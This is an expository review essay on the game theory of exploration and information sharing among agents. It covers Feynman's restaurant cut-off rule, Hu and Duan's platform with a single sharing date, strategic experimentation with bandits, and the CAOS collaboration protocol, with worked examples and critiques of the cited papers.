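The cut-off is about 0.586 with one round left, 0.768 with ten and 0.865 with forty.

The solution is $u=\sqrt{n}/(\sqrt{n}+1)$, where $n=k+1$ is the number of rounds left, including the present one. Richard Feynman wrote it down in the late 1970s, after a friend at a Thai restaurant wondered whether to order his usual ginger chicken. Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, deciphered his notes and proved the rule optimal. They also had 2,520 people each play the game once, alone, for 7, 14 or 28 nights. People's cut-offs fell roughly in a straight line as the share of nights remaining shrank, whereas the optimal cut-off follows a curve. In the first few nights, people explored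 more than the line implies. Their scores were still close to the best possible.

So the theory is a reasonable guide to how people search alone. The experiment doesn't show whether they would hide what they find, because the players had nobody to share it with.

### Seventy trials where thirty would do

In the ten-agent example, an agent searching alone has a cut-off of 0.876 in round 1 and tries about seven options on average before she settles. The ten agents together therefore make about seventy trials. The planner in the last section's table needed thirty, and myopic agents under open sharing stop after about ten.

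Hu and Duan call this over-exploration. Each agent is right to search this long, since the others will tell her nothing until the end. But the group wastes effort, because ten agents each search separately for a good option when any one of those options would have served all ten.

The search loses the group more reward than it gains. On an open platform, far-sighted agents collect about 44.4 each over the 51 rounds, while myopic agents collect 46.0. An agent on her own does much better by planning ahead, earning about 44.4 instead of 37.75. But a group does worse when all its members plan ahead, because planning gives them a reason not to share what they find.

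### One date for sharing

Hu and Duan apply the same reasoning to any schedule of open and silent rounds. If the platform is open in several rounds, agents hide their finds until the last open round, so the earlier ones have no effect. The designer therefore only has to choose one round, $T_1$. The platform lets agents post once, at the end of that round, and blocks communication in every other round.

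Agents are willing to post on the date because communication is blocked afterwards. They won't hear from each other again, so no one gains by hiding a find to keep the others searching. An always-open platform gives the same result as choosing $T_1=T-1$, the latest date at which posts are still useful.

The rule also changes how agents search before the date. Let $G(r)$ be the chance that an agent's best observed reward at the date is at most $r$. Hu and Duan's cut-off for a round $t$ up to $T_1$ solves

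$$u_t-\mu=(T_1-t)\int_{u_t}^1(1-F(r))\,dr+(T-T_1)\int_{u_t}^1 G(r)^{N-1}(1-F(r))\,dr,$$

provided that $u_t$ is above the cut-off that applies just after the date. The first term is what a find earns its owner before the date. The second is what it earns her afterwards, and the factor $G(r)^{N-1}$ is there because by then her find is worth something to her only if it beats everybody else's. With many agents that is unlikely, so she has less reason to search and the cut-off drops.

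$G$ in turn depends on the cut-offs, so the two have to be solved for together. For any $r$ above all the cut-offs, $1-G(r)$ is $1-F(r)$ multiplied by the expected number of options she tries, because she stops as soon as an option exceeds $r$.

After the date, each agent is on her own for good and uses the lone searcher's rule with $k=T-t$. That cut-off can be much higher than the one she used just before. If the group's best find is below the new cut-off, agents who had stopped searching start again, so the formula above needs a correction. Hu and Duan's full version includes it.

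In the ten-agent example, suppose agents may post only after round 2. The cut-offs are about 0.65 in round 1 and 0.59 in round 2, far below the 0.876 and 0.875 for an agent searching alone. An agent who finds 0.7 at the start would keep searching if she were alone, but here she stops and waits for the others' results. In round 3 the cut-off rises to 0.874. The best option the ten agents have found is below that only about one time in eighteen, and in those cases everyone resumes searching. On average, each agent tries a little over two options in the whole game.

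| Arrangement, ten agents and 51 rounds | Total per agent |
|---|---|
| Far-sighted, no communication at all | 44.4 |
| Far-sighted, platform always open | 44.4 |
| Myopic, platform always open | 46.0 |
| Far-sighted, one sharing date after round 0 | 46.9 |
| Myopic, one sharing date after round 2 | 47.3 |
| Far-sighted, one sharing date after round 2 | 47.7 |
| Planner: all explore for three rounds, then pool | 48.0 |

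Opening the platform after round 3 does as well as opening it after round 2, to the first decimal place, and opening it later does worse. Agents still free-ride, searching less than the planner would like because each counts on the others. But the loss from this is only about 0.3 per agent, compared with about 3.5 when the platform is always open.

In this example, sharing after round 2 is best for both far-sighted and myopic agents. For myopic agents, it is equivalent to the two silent rounds of the last section. Blocking communication after that does myopic agents practically no harm, since by then they have almost certainly all stopped searching. A designer who doesn't know which kind of agent uses the site could therefore set the same date either way. I don't expect the two best dates to match exactly in general, but both rules start with a short silence.

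To find the best date, Hu and Duan's algorithm tries every possible $T_1$ and keeps the one with the highest welfare. The cut-offs after the date are the same as the lone searcher's, so the algorithm computes them once and reuses them. It finds the cut-offs before the date by Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated correction, starting from the lone searcher's values. Each of the $T$ dates takes a number of steps proportional to $T$, so the total grows with $T^2$.

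This argument has a small gap. Hu and Duan's corrections treat each equation as depending only on its own cut-off, though every cut-off also affects the other equations through $G$. The corrections are therefore approximate, and the $T^2$ bound assumes that they converge quickly whatever the date. This hardly matters for horizons of fifty or a hundred rounds, where a slower method would also work.

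### Hotels in Athens

Hu and Duan tested the rule in a simulation based on ratings of 825 Athens hotels on Booking.com. They rescaled each hotel's average rating to lie between 0 and 1, which gave a mean of 0.49, and fitted a smooth distribution to the results to serve as $F$. They then simulated 20, 30 or 50 guests choosing hotels, with $T=50$.

With the platform always open, each guest collects 41.8 in total, whatever the number of guests, as one would expect if guests hardly share anything. With the best single date, each collects more than 46.7. A total of 46.7 would be a gain of just under 12 per cent, though Hu and Duan describe the gain as at least 12 per cent. The gain rises with the number of guests, because more of them now contribute to the pool.

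Hu and Duan contradict themselves on how the best date moves as the group grows. In the same sentence they say that more agents delay it and that more agents bring it forward. In the example with evenly spread rewards it comes forward. Ten agents should share after round 2 or 3, but fifty should share straight after round 0, when the best of their fifty finds already averages 0.98 and another round of private search can add very little. (The published algorithm would miss this, because it starts looking at round 1.)

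Two further runs relax the assumption that a hotel is worth the same to everyone on every visit. In one, Hu and Duan add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each observed reward. In the other, they give each simulated guest her own tastes, based on the spread of customers' ratings for the same hotel. Both runs have 30 guests and $T=80$, and in both the algorithm picks round 4 as the date. The results are averages over 500 repetitions.

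In both, guests earn more per round under the rule than on the open platform even before round 4. Nothing has been posted by then, so the difference must come from the lower cut-offs. Guests stop searching for themselves because they expect news soon. After round 4 they move to the best hotel anyone has found, while guests on the open platform improve slowly until the last round.

Hu and Duan also varied $T$ from 10 to 80 with 50 guests. The rule beat the open platform at every $T$, and its gain grew with $T$. Noise reduced the gain slightly. Differing tastes increased the gain for $T$ up to about 50 and reduced it a little for larger $T$. Hu and Duan attribute the increase to a more varied group being more likely to come across highly rated hotels. They suggest that over a longer stay, the mismatch between the guests' tastes and an algorithm designed for identical guests adds up.

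I would not put much weight on these two runs. The simulated guests follow the cut-offs for the noiseless case because Hu and Duan argue that small noise barely changes the best strategy. That seems fair for a standard deviation of 0.1, but real hotel stays may vary more, and a guest who knows that one visit can mislead her has a reason to go back and check.

More importantly, no people took part. The simulated guests use the cut-offs and keep their finds secret until the last useful round because Hu and Duan programmed them to. The simulation shows how much the theory's rule would gain on a realistic distribution of hotel quality if people behaved as the theory assumes, but it is not evidence that they do. The ratings behind it exist only because travellers posted them, on a site that is open all year, without waiting for a final round. This doesn't refute the theory, because those travellers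 may never have expected to gain from each other's later stays in Athens. But people also post reviews for reasons the model leaves out, such as goodwill or annoyance.

### What if agents could agree on a date themselves?

Hu and Duan's open platform does badly because everyone keeps quiet until round 49. But a platform that is open in every round also has an equilibrium in which all ten agents expect each other to post after round 2 and never again. Until then, hiding is best because the others are about to post. When the time comes, an agent loses nothing by posting, because nobody will report to her later anyway. Afterward, her posts can't bring her any information, because nobody else will post.

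It gives each agent 47.7, the same as the designer's best single date. Hu and Duan choose the equilibrium with posting in round $T-1$ because they say it is best for everyone, but it is best only among those in which nobody posts earlier. If they applied the same criterion to all the equilibria of the open platform, they would choose one at least as good as the designed rule, and the rule would have no advantage. In the hotel simulation, the gain of nearly 12 per cent is the difference between sharing on the best date and sharing on the worst date they plot.

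Hu and Duan's choice still has some merit, because the agreement to post after round 2 is fragile. If each agent thinks there is a small chance that some of the others will post again in round 20, she would rather hide a good find in round 2 so that they keep searching, and the agreement fails. This doubt can't arise in round 49, because no later post is of any use. The designer's rule removes the doubt at the earlier date by closing the platform, and I think it is best understood as a way to give agents a credible deadline.

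The rule could fail if guests can compare notes on another website after the date, because they then have a reason to hold back on the date itself. With myopic agents, the danger was that news would leak during the silence. Far-sighted agents don't want to leak anything before the date, so the danger is that they expect to talk afterwards.

### What if agents could punish silence?

So far, an agent's decision to post has not depended on whether the others posted before. If agents can take that into account, the case for withholding is much weaker. Suppose everyone posts after every round as long as everyone else does, but nobody ever posts again once anybody is caught hiding a find. The agent who found 0.95 then gains nothing by hiding it, because her only reason to do so was to hear what the others would find later, and they will no longer tell her.

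The threat is also credible. Once all the others have stopped posting, an agent loses nothing by doing the same.

Under this arrangement, the ten agents pool their finds after round 0. From then on, each could ignore all further posts and search alone, which would give her 46.9 on average, as in the table. Later posts can only add to that, so the group gets at least 46.9 per agent without any restriction on communication. Reaching 46.9 achieves about three-quarters of the improvement from 44.4 to 47.7. In this example, then, most of the sharing date's benefit comes from getting agents to share early, and at most a quarter comes from restricting what they hear.

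Game theorists have long known that threats of this kind can work in games with a fixed end. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, equilibrium play in a long enough game can come close to almost any average payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure for herself. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, trace results like this to the last stretch of the game having more than one equilibrium. Players can then threaten each other with the worse one, which keeps them cooperating earlier in the game. If there is only one equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, players have no such threat and cooperation unravels from the end.

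Hu and Duan's game is one of the games that can end in more than one way. It can end with everybody posting in round 49 or with nobody posting, and agents prefer the former. The theorems don't apply to it directly because they are about repeating the same game, and here agents know more in each round than in the last. The calculation above avoids this problem by using silence for the rest of the game as the punishment.

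The punishment requires that the others notice when somebody hides a find. The 1998 paper's main result assumes that every player sees everything the others have done. In our example, noticing is no problem after round 0, because all ten agents had to try something and a missing post shows who hid a find. Later, the group's best find may be good enough that an agent is supposed to go back to it. She could instead try a new option in secret and keep quiet if it turns out well. Hu and Duan's agents don't see each other's choices, so the others couldn't tell her from an agent who did as expected.

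If agents can verify one another's choices as well as their rewards, a group can shut out only the member who withheld results, as Barnea and colleagues propose, which is better than punishing everyone. Hu and Duan's platform offers neither check. But it already gathers everyone's results, so it could perhaps publish who has posted and who hasn't. That would be a smaller change to a review site than closing it after the third day.

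## Two experimenters who see each other's choices but not their results

Hu and Duan's far-sighted agents hide a good find because the others may still turn up a better one. They would not have that reason if a single success settled the only open question. Economists have studied this case, usually with one familiar option and one unfamiliar option that everyone can try. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (a title Renault and colleagues later reused), give the example of two diners with the same tastes who find a new dish on a menu they know well. Each diner sees what the other orders. They can do better if neither sees how the other's dish turned out, provided they may talk.

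### One success settles the question

In every round, each of two players picks a safe option or a risky one. The safe option pays 1. The risky option is either good for both players or bad for both. If it is good, it pays 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, an average of 2 a round. If it is bad, it never pays anything. One payment therefore proves that the risky option is good, and a player who knows this picks it in every later round. These payoffs are illustrative and fit the assumptions of Heidhues and colleagues.

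Failures are weaker evidence, since a good option also fails nine times in ten. Let $p$ be the probability that the players initially give to the option being good, and $\pi$ the chance of success on a good one. By Bayes' rule, the probability after $n$ failures and no success is

$$B(n,p)=\frac{p(1-\pi)^n}{p(1-\pi)^n+1-p}.$$

A myopic player takes the risky option as long as it earns at least 1 on average this round. Its average is $2p$, so her cut-off belief is $1/2$. Suppose she starts at $p=0.7$. Eight failures bring her belief to 0.501, so she tries a ninth time, and if that fails, her belief drops to 0.475 and she stops. Two players who try in every round and pool their results reach 0.501 after four rounds of failures.

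Far-sighted players keep trying for longer because a success would benefit them in every later round. The game has no last round, and a payoff one round from now counts for $\delta=0.9$ of a payoff today. An extra 1 in every round after the current one is therefore worth $\delta/(1-\delta)=9$. A player on her own gives up $1-2p$ by trying once more, and with probability $0.1p$ she gains 9. She is indifferent when $1-2p=0.9p$, which gives $p=0.345$.

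If a planner has both players try at once, each gives up $1-2p$ but gains the 9 if either succeeds. At least one succeeds with probability $0.19p$, so the cut-off solves $1-2p=1.71p$ and falls to 0.270.

| Who decides, starting from 0.7 | Stops when the belief is below | Failures before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic player alone | 0.500 | 9 |
| Far-sighted player alone | 0.345 | 15 |
| Planner with two players | 0.270 | 18, nine each |

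Heidhues and colleagues also consider a planner who may have one player experiment while the other plays safe. The planner does this in at most one round, so treating the players alike reduces payoffs only slightly, and in this example not at all.

### Open sharing stops where a lone player would

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, let players see everyone else's choices and results. They identify two opposing forces, free-riding and an *encouragement effect*, where a player experiments more now so that others will experiment more later and their information will reach her sooner. Payoffs are noisy and information arrives continuously, so a run of good results makes everyone somewhat more optimistic, and the others' further experiments still teach the first player something.

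*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) replaces the trickle with single breakthroughs, as in the example above, but in continuous time. Its examples are health authorities testing a new drug against an established one and oil companies exploring a new site. Encouragement then disappears, because a player can make others keener to experiment only by having a breakthrough, and after a breakthrough she has nothing left to learn from them.

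Let $s$ be what the safe option earns per unit of time, $g$ what a good risky option earns on average, and $\mu$ the discount rate divided by the rate of breakthroughs. The cut-off for a planner with $N$ players is

$$p^*_N=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(g-s)+\mu s}.$$

With $s=1$, $g=2$ and $\mu=1$, which closely matches the example, this is $1/(N+2)$. One player should stop at $1/3$, two at $1/4$ and ten at $1/12$. But in the only symmetric equilibrium in which players act on their shared belief alone, everybody stops at $1/3$ regardless of the number of players, so adding players doesn't increase the total amount of experimentation.

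Players also experiment more slowly. Below a certain belief, each divides her time between the two options and leaves some of the experimenting to the others. Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003), in an earlier draft of the same paper, prove that this slows learning so much that the shared belief never reaches the cut-off. The table uses their formulas with a starting belief of 0.7 and a good option that produces a breakthrough on average once in ten weeks of use. The welfare columns give each player's average weekly gain over the safe option, with later weeks discounted.

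| Players | Weeks of trials in total, open sharing | Weeks of trials in total, planner | Gain alone | Gain, open sharing | Gain, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.4 | 19.5 | 0.432 | 0.458 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 32.5 | 0.432 | 0.484 | 0.597 |

Open sharing achieves about three-fifths of what the planner would add to the lone player's gain when there are two players, and less than a third when there are ten. The welfare gap for two players is only about 4 per cent of the planner's gain, and much of it comes from delay.

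Players can reduce the delay by taking turns. Keller and colleagues show that, over the range where players split their time in the symmetric equilibrium, equilibria in which one tries while the other waits give a higher total payoff, and more so if the players share the burden evenly. If the players swap roles only finitely many times, someone has to make the last trial. She knows that nobody will follow her if she fails, so she makes it only if it would be worthwhile for her alone. If they swap infinitely often, in ever shorter turns, there is no last trial, and the total amount of experimentation comes close to the planner's, though it still happens too slowly.

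The encouragement effect is absent because a single success proves that the risky option is good. In *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, Keller and Rady (2009) let the worse type of risky option pay out occasionally too. A payout is then evidence that the option is the better type, but not proof, and the encouragement effect returns.

Heidhues and colleagues strengthen the negative result for games played in separate rounds. Let $K$ be the number of failures after which a lone player stops. They prove that in any equilibrium with public results, including equilibria with threats or random choices, the two players together make $K-1$, $K$ or $K+1$ trials if none succeeds. They make $K-1$ only if the belief lands exactly on the lone player's cut-off.

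The upper limit holds because there must be a last trial, and whoever makes it needs a belief of at least 0.345. There must be a last trial because nobody experiments below the planner's cut-off, since doing so would leave at least one player worse off than staying safe. The lower limit holds because, if everyone stopped while the belief was above 0.345, each player would face the lone player's problem and start again. In the example, the total is therefore 15 or 16, while the planner wants 18.

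The number of trials also gives little information about when they happen. After fourteen public failures, the belief is 0.348, one more trial is barely worth making, and each player would much rather the other made it. In the symmetric equilibrium from that point, each tries with a probability of about 0.3 per cent a round, so on average about 150 rounds pass before either does.

A mediator does not solve this. In the published version of their paper, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) let a mediator send players messages about what to do. With public results, experimentation still stops at the lone player's threshold, so a designer who leaves every result visible cannot raise the total by adding recommendations. The exceptions are in continuous time, where, as Renault and colleagues note, players can overcome free-riding if their strategies depend on more than the current belief.

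### Why players tell the truth when nobody can check

Now suppose players see each other's choices but not payoffs, and can exchange cheap-talk messages before each round. Heidhues and colleagues first show that such messages can restore everything open sharing achieves.

A player who has just had a success knows that the risky option is good and will take it forever. Nothing the other player does can then help or harm her, so she may as well report the success. If a player who has failed claims a success, the other will believe her and take the risky option forever, whatever its results. The liar could then learn nothing from the other's choices, so telling the truth is at least as good for her.

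For every equilibrium under open sharing, there is thus an equilibrium with hidden results in which the players make the same trials at the same times. Hiding results also allows the players to tell each other the results later.

### Nine rounds and one report

In the plan that achieves the planner's optimum, both players try the risky option for as many rounds as the planner would want, nine in the example, and reveal nothing about their results until then. At the start of the tenth round, each reports whether she has had a success. If either has, both take the risky option forever. If neither has, the pooled record is eighteen failures, the belief is 0.259, and both switch to the safe option for good. Each player gains 0.476 a round over the safe option, against 0.432 alone.

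Under open sharing, this plan fails from the sixth round. By then, ten public failures would have lowered the belief to 0.449, so each trial loses money in the round it is made, and each player hopes the other will make it. With delayed reports, each player has seen only her own failures. She learns nothing from the other's continued trials, since the plan requires them whether or not the other has succeeded. Even before her ninth trial, her belief is 0.501, so the trial covers its cost.

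She could still pause to learn the other's results early, because a pause leads both players to report at once. Heidhues and colleagues assume that the players then carry on as they would under open sharing. The pauser gives up a trial worth at least the safe payoff, and both players then do worse than they would have under the plan. The early news doesn't help her either, because the planner, who would have known all the results from the start, would still have told her to keep trying in those rounds.

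This construction works if a player's belief takes at least as long to fall to the myopic cut-off from her own failures alone as it would take to fall to the planner's cut-off from the pooled failures. Heidhues and colleagues give a threshold for the starting belief above which this always holds. The threshold is 0.741 in the example, but exceeding it is not necessary, since a direct check shows that 0.7 also works, though only just.

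The requirement is much harder to meet when players are patient. With $\delta=0.99$, the planner wants 19 rounds of trials starting from a belief of 0.7, but the players' own failures would push their beliefs below one half long before then. The general threshold rises to about 0.955. Shorter rounds do not help, because they let players act more often but hardly change how much a week of failures lowers a belief.

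More players make it easier. If ten players with the same payoffs pooled their results, a planner would have them stop after three rounds. After failing twice, each player would start the third round with a belief of 0.654. Heidhues and colleagues caution that with more than two players they can rule out early pauses only under an extra condition, such as a low chance of success per round.

### When trials cost something from the start

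Players who begin with a belief of 0.5 need a different reason to keep trying. The planner would have both try for five rounds, but after one failure of her own a player expects to lose by trying. Before the fifth trial her belief is 0.396, and she loses 0.21 on average by trying that round. She would like to pause and learn from the other player's later trials.

Heidhues and colleagues deter this through the other player's beliefs. If a player pauses in any round after the first, the other takes this as proof that she has already had a success and can therefore be careless. The other then takes the risky option forever and never reports again. Because the other player's actions no longer depend on her results, the pauser learns nothing from them and has to continue as if alone, which is worth less to her than following the plan.

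A pause in the first round cannot have this meaning, because nobody has had a success by then. The players respond to it by reporting truthfully and continuing as under open sharing, which is a milder punishment. The construction therefore still needs a minimum starting belief, about 0.375 in the example, but this is lower than the myopic cut-off. As rounds become shorter, skipping the first trial saves less, and the plan eventually works from any belief above the planner's cut-off.

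The weak point is what the other player infers from a pause. A player who knows that the option is good loses by taking the safe one, so she is very unlikely to pause. It is much more natural to conclude that a player who pauses has failed every time. Heidhues and colleagues concede that one may not find these beliefs convincing, and they answer with the delayed-report construction, in which a pause does signal failure.

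They also describe a change to the model that makes punishing a pause more natural. Suppose a bad option sometimes reveals that it is bad, as when a research project runs into an impossibility proof. If such news arrives less often on a bad option than successes do on a good one, players still become more pessimistic when they see neither. A player who pauses after the first round then appears to have received the bad news, so the other stops. The pauser again loses the information she hoped to get without experimenting herself.

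*Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) raises an objection that also affects the reports. A player who believes a claimed success keeps believing it even if the claimant then returns to the safe option. Suppose instead that she concluded the claim was false and stopped too. In the example, a player with nine failures could claim a success at the start of the tenth round and take the safe option. If the other player had no success either, she would make one more trial before noticing. The liar would learn the result from the other player's next choice while taking the safe option herself. That extra trial is worth about 0.21 to the liar, a fifth of what the safe option earns in a round, so she would lie.

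This matters less if successes leave evidence. Heidhues and colleagues point out that both constructions still work when a player can prove a success. No one can then falsely claim one, and a player who has succeeded doesn't mind waiting until the agreed date to show her proof. The plan is therefore safer on a platform that can verify good results but cannot force anyone to disclose them, as in Hu and Duan's model, than under pure cheap talk.

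### What the plan asks of a designer

A designer who wants this outcome needs to hide results, leave choices visible and set one date for reporting. In the 2015 version, a yes-or-no message is enough if the chance of success is not too high and the players start out optimistic enough. Heidhues and colleagues note that the players could do without messages if everyone followed the plan. In the tenth round, each could take the risky option only if she has had a success, and the other would see that choice one round later. The messages matter mainly because they give the players a simple way to continue after someone departs from the plan.

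When results are hidden, the planner's outcome is one equilibrium, but the designer cannot count on the players reaching it. The outcomes of open sharing remain equilibria too, since the players may tell each other everything after each round. Closing the channel until the reporting date, as Hu and Duan's designer does, would prevent this.

Another possibility is to make stopping irreversible. A player who can never return to the risky option cannot wait for the other's results and then use them. Heidhues and colleagues observe that she then faces the same choice as the planner. If she tries the risky option, she runs one trial and learns the results of two, and if she stops, she gets the safe payoff for good. The planner's plan for two players is then easy to support, with truthful reports throughout. A clinic that drops out of a drug trial might face such a rule, but a diner would not.

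All of this assumes that a success leaves nothing to learn. With payoffs like those of Bolton and Harris, a player who has had a good run still wants the other to keep experimenting, so she has a reason to overstate her results. The argument for truthful reports does not cover that case. Horner and Skrzypacz point out that economists have solved such games for only a limited class of payoff distributions, with two possible states of the world.

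### When choices are the only messages

Renault and colleagues study a setting without messages. Two players take turns, and each sees the other's choices but not the other's results. A player who has had a success keeps taking the risky option, so each can learn something from the other's persistence. But a player may also persist without a success.

A small example shows how this can help. Suppose the risky option, if good, pays 4 half the time, so it again averages 2, while the safe option pays 1. The starting belief that the risky option is good is 0.48, and next round's payoffs count half as much as today's. Under open sharing, the first player tries the risky option, and if she fails, the belief drops to 0.316. Another trial would then lower the second player's expected payoff today by 0.37 and raise her expected later payoffs by only 0.16, so she chooses the safe option. There is then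 only one trial, although the planner would want two.

With hidden results, the second player does not know that the first one failed. Her belief is still 0.48, and she gives up only 0.04 by trying. She knows that the first player's next choice will reveal the first result, so her trial matters only if the first one failed and hers succeeds. That possibility is worth 0.12 to her, so she tries. The players make the two trials that the planner wants and then stop unless one of them has succeeded.

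The first player could try again after a failure to look successful and get the second player to make another trial. Renault and colleagues call the lowest belief at which this is worthwhile the *encouragement cut-off*. It lies below the lone player's cut-off because the first player bears the loss from only one of the two trials. Here the encouragement cut-off is 0.381 and the first player's belief is 0.316, so she does not pretend to have succeeded.

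They prove that in every equilibrium the players make at least as many trials with hidden results as with open sharing, and that they eventually stop if the option is bad. Their sharper results concern equilibria without random choices in which a pause always means that the pauser has failed so far. If the starting belief is above the lone player's cut-off and the option is bad, the number of trials $N_e$ satisfies

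$$N^{**}-2\ \le\ N_e\ \le\ 2N^{**},$$

where $N^{**}$ is the planner's number. The lower bound holds because the players go on until their belief falls to the encouragement cut-off, which at most two further failures would take below the planner's. The upper bound holds because each player's own failures alone eventually take her below the encouragement cut-off, whatever she thinks of the other's persistence. At worst, each makes the planner's full number of trials separately.

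Hiding results thus leads to roughly the right amount of exploration or too much, whereas open sharing leads to too little. With the payoffs of the main example and a starting belief of 0.7, the planner's number of trials is again 18. The encouragement cut-off is 0.276, which also takes 18 failures to reach. Any such equilibrium would have between 18 and 36 trials, compared with 15 under open sharing. The extra trials can bring little benefit. If both players tried for 18 rounds and only then learned each other's results, each would gain 0.443 a round, barely more than the 0.432 a player gets alone.

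That extreme is not an equilibrium here, because before the thirty-sixth trial the second player is about to learn the outcomes of all eighteen of the first player's trials without making another of her own. She would need a belief of 0.468 to make one more, and hers is 0.280. Renault and colleagues show that, for suitable payoffs and starting beliefs, the ratio of actual to planned trials can still get arbitrarily close to 2. Without the restriction on what a pause means, they find equilibria with a ratio of about 2.3.

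The bounds are significantly limited because the equilibria they describe may not exist. For some starting beliefs close to the lone player's cut-off, none exist when players are very patient, unless a good option succeeds almost every time. The players must then choose at random at some points. In one such equilibrium, which Renault and colleagues describe, the players make one, two or three trials when the planner wants two, and they sometimes stop with a belief still above the encouragement cut-off.

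## Sharing only with those who share: collaboration enforced by exclusion

The platforms discussed so far can choose when to open, but they must send the same reports to every member, so a diner who never tries anything new still hears about every good restaurant. If agents can choose whom they tell, they can give their results only to those who do a share of the exploring. Barnea and colleagues build on this idea with a protocol called CAOS, short for "Collaborating Agents with Optimistic Stopping".

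The same $m$ agents stay for all $T$ rounds and choose among the same $K$ options, whose rewards vary randomly around fixed averages. They start with a common prior, meaning that they all assign the same probabilities to the options' possible average rewards. Each agent's choices and rewards are private, but she can prove them to anyone she likes or keep them to herself. Agents do not pay each other. Barnea and colleagues have in mind hospitals that compare treatments over many years, and AI agents that write code or do research for different users.

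### The equilibria to avoid

The two poor equilibria from the first section exist whenever sharing is voluntary. When nobody else shares, an agent that starts sharing gets nothing in return.

When one agent broadcasts and the rest free-ride, the broadcaster loses nothing by sharing, since the others would tell her nothing anyway. The free riders may still explore, although Barnea and colleagues describe them as not exploring at all. In the town with ten diners, a diner who hears one other result still gains by trying a new restaurant herself on the first evening, so the nine free riders explore too and keep what they find to themselves. The ten collect about 19.7 in total, compared with 18.6 if nobody shares and 23.2 under the planner.

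CAOS does not remove these equilibria. It is a set of strategies that the agents could all adopt, and an agent benefits from adopting it only if the others do too.

### The protocol, step by step

The protocol takes two strategies as given. One is a group plan, which assigns an option to every member in every round. The other is the best strategy for an agent on her own. Each round then has five steps:

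1. Each member estimates what she will earn if she stays and compares it with what she would earn alone. If staying is no better, she leaves for good and stops sharing.
2. Everyone who stays plays the option that the plan assigns to her.
3. The members show each other which options they played.
4. They exchange rewards, but only with members who showed their choice and played as assigned.
5. Each member forwards the rewards she has just received to the same members.

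Suppose the ten diners plan to try ten new restaurants on the first evening and then all go to the best place they know. Each diner who follows this plan expects a total of 2.32 over the three evenings. If all results were public, a diner could do better by returning to the known place on the first evening while the other nine explore. She would expect 0.6 instead of 0.5 that evening, lose very little from having nine results instead of ten, and expect 2.40 in total.

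Under CAOS, the others see where she ate before they tell her anything, so she gets none of their results and collects 0.6 three times, for a total of 1.80. If she had left at the start and searched alone, she would have expected 1.86, still far below 2.32.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If the diners exchanged rewards first, the free rider would have the nine results before anyone noticed what she had done, and exclusion would come too late to hurt her.

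Step 5 prevents a subtler trick, in which a member tells only some of the others about her reward so that they form different beliefs and disagree about whether to go on. Because compliant members forward the rewards they learn of, a reward known to one of them is soon known to all.

A member could also play as assigned, receive everyone's rewards in step 4 and send nothing. She would then know what she would have known by complying, but she would hear nothing more. This can't make her better off, though she is equally well off if there is nothing more to hear, as with the diners after the first evening. The equilibrium therefore depends on members reporting when they are indifferent.

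That is a weakness if reporting takes any effort. Nobody would bother to report in the last useful exchange. Being excluded after the second-to-last exchange would then do no harm, so nobody would report in that one either, and the same reasoning rules out reporting in every earlier exchange. A trusted platform could prevent this by collecting the rewards and releasing them only to members who have sent in their own. Reporting would then be worthwhile even in the last exchange, because members could not see the other results without it. Barnea and colleagues' agents have no such platform and send messages directly to each other.

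### What staying is worth

In the first step, each member must predict the rest of the game, including when the others will leave. Barnea and colleagues' procedure for this, the Optimistic Expected Reward, works backwards from the last round.

It is simplest when the plan gives all members the same expected reward in every round. Let $h$ be everything the members know at the start of round $t$, $h'$ what they will know after sharing that round's results, and $B_t(h)$ the value of acting alone from then on. In a version that keeps either the whole group or nobody, the value of being a member is

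$$V_t(h)=\max\{B_t(h),\ \mathbb{E}[\,r_t+V_{t+1}(h')\mid h\,]\},$$

where $r_t$ is her reward in round $t$. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the group will continue whenever continuing is worthwhile for its members.

On the second evening, staying and leaving are worth the same to the diners because everyone already knows where to go, so the group dissolves. On the first evening, staying is worth 2.32 and leaving is worth 1.86, so all ten stay.

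If the plan treats members differently, some may want to leave before others. The full procedure then checks the possible groups from largest to smallest and picks the first in which every member strictly prefers staying. With $m$ agents, it checks up to $2^m$ groups, which is 1,024 for ten agents and over a billion for thirty. The all-or-nothing version needs less computation because it considers only the full group and the empty one, so one member's departure ends the collaboration. Barnea and colleagues prove the same regret guarantees for both versions.

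Backward induction shows that the estimate is correct in equilibrium, even though it relies on the other members acting on their own estimates. After the last round there is nothing left to earn, so the estimate is correct at that point. Suppose it is correct for round $t+1$. Members enter round $t$ with identical records because of the forwarding step, so they all compute the same group and then act as the calculation assumed. The estimate is therefore correct for round $t$ as well.

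A member who deviates from the plan gets at most what she could earn alone. The protocol already lets her go alone whenever that is at least as good as staying, so she cannot gain by deviating, and following the plan is an equilibrium.

### After someone breaks the rules

The equilibrium argument assumes that nobody has departed from the plan. Once somebody has, following it may no longer make sense. For example, an agent who has left might pass information to one member but not to another. The second member can't find out, because agents can prove what they observed but not that a message was never sent. Members would then have different records, and their calculations would disagree.

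The extended version of CAOS begins each round with a roll call, in which every agent reports whether she knows of any past departure from the protocol. If anyone says yes, all agents search alone for the rest of the game. Barnea and colleagues prove that at least two agents know of any first departure. An agent who knows of one gains nothing by denying it if she expects another to report it. This makes the extended protocol a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by departing from it after any history, including one with earlier departures.

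The argument is correct, but honest reporting here is fragile. One of the two agents who know of the violation may be the offender, as when a member withholds her reward from just one other member. If each expects the other to keep quiet, both strictly prefer to keep quiet, because a report would end a collaboration that benefits them.

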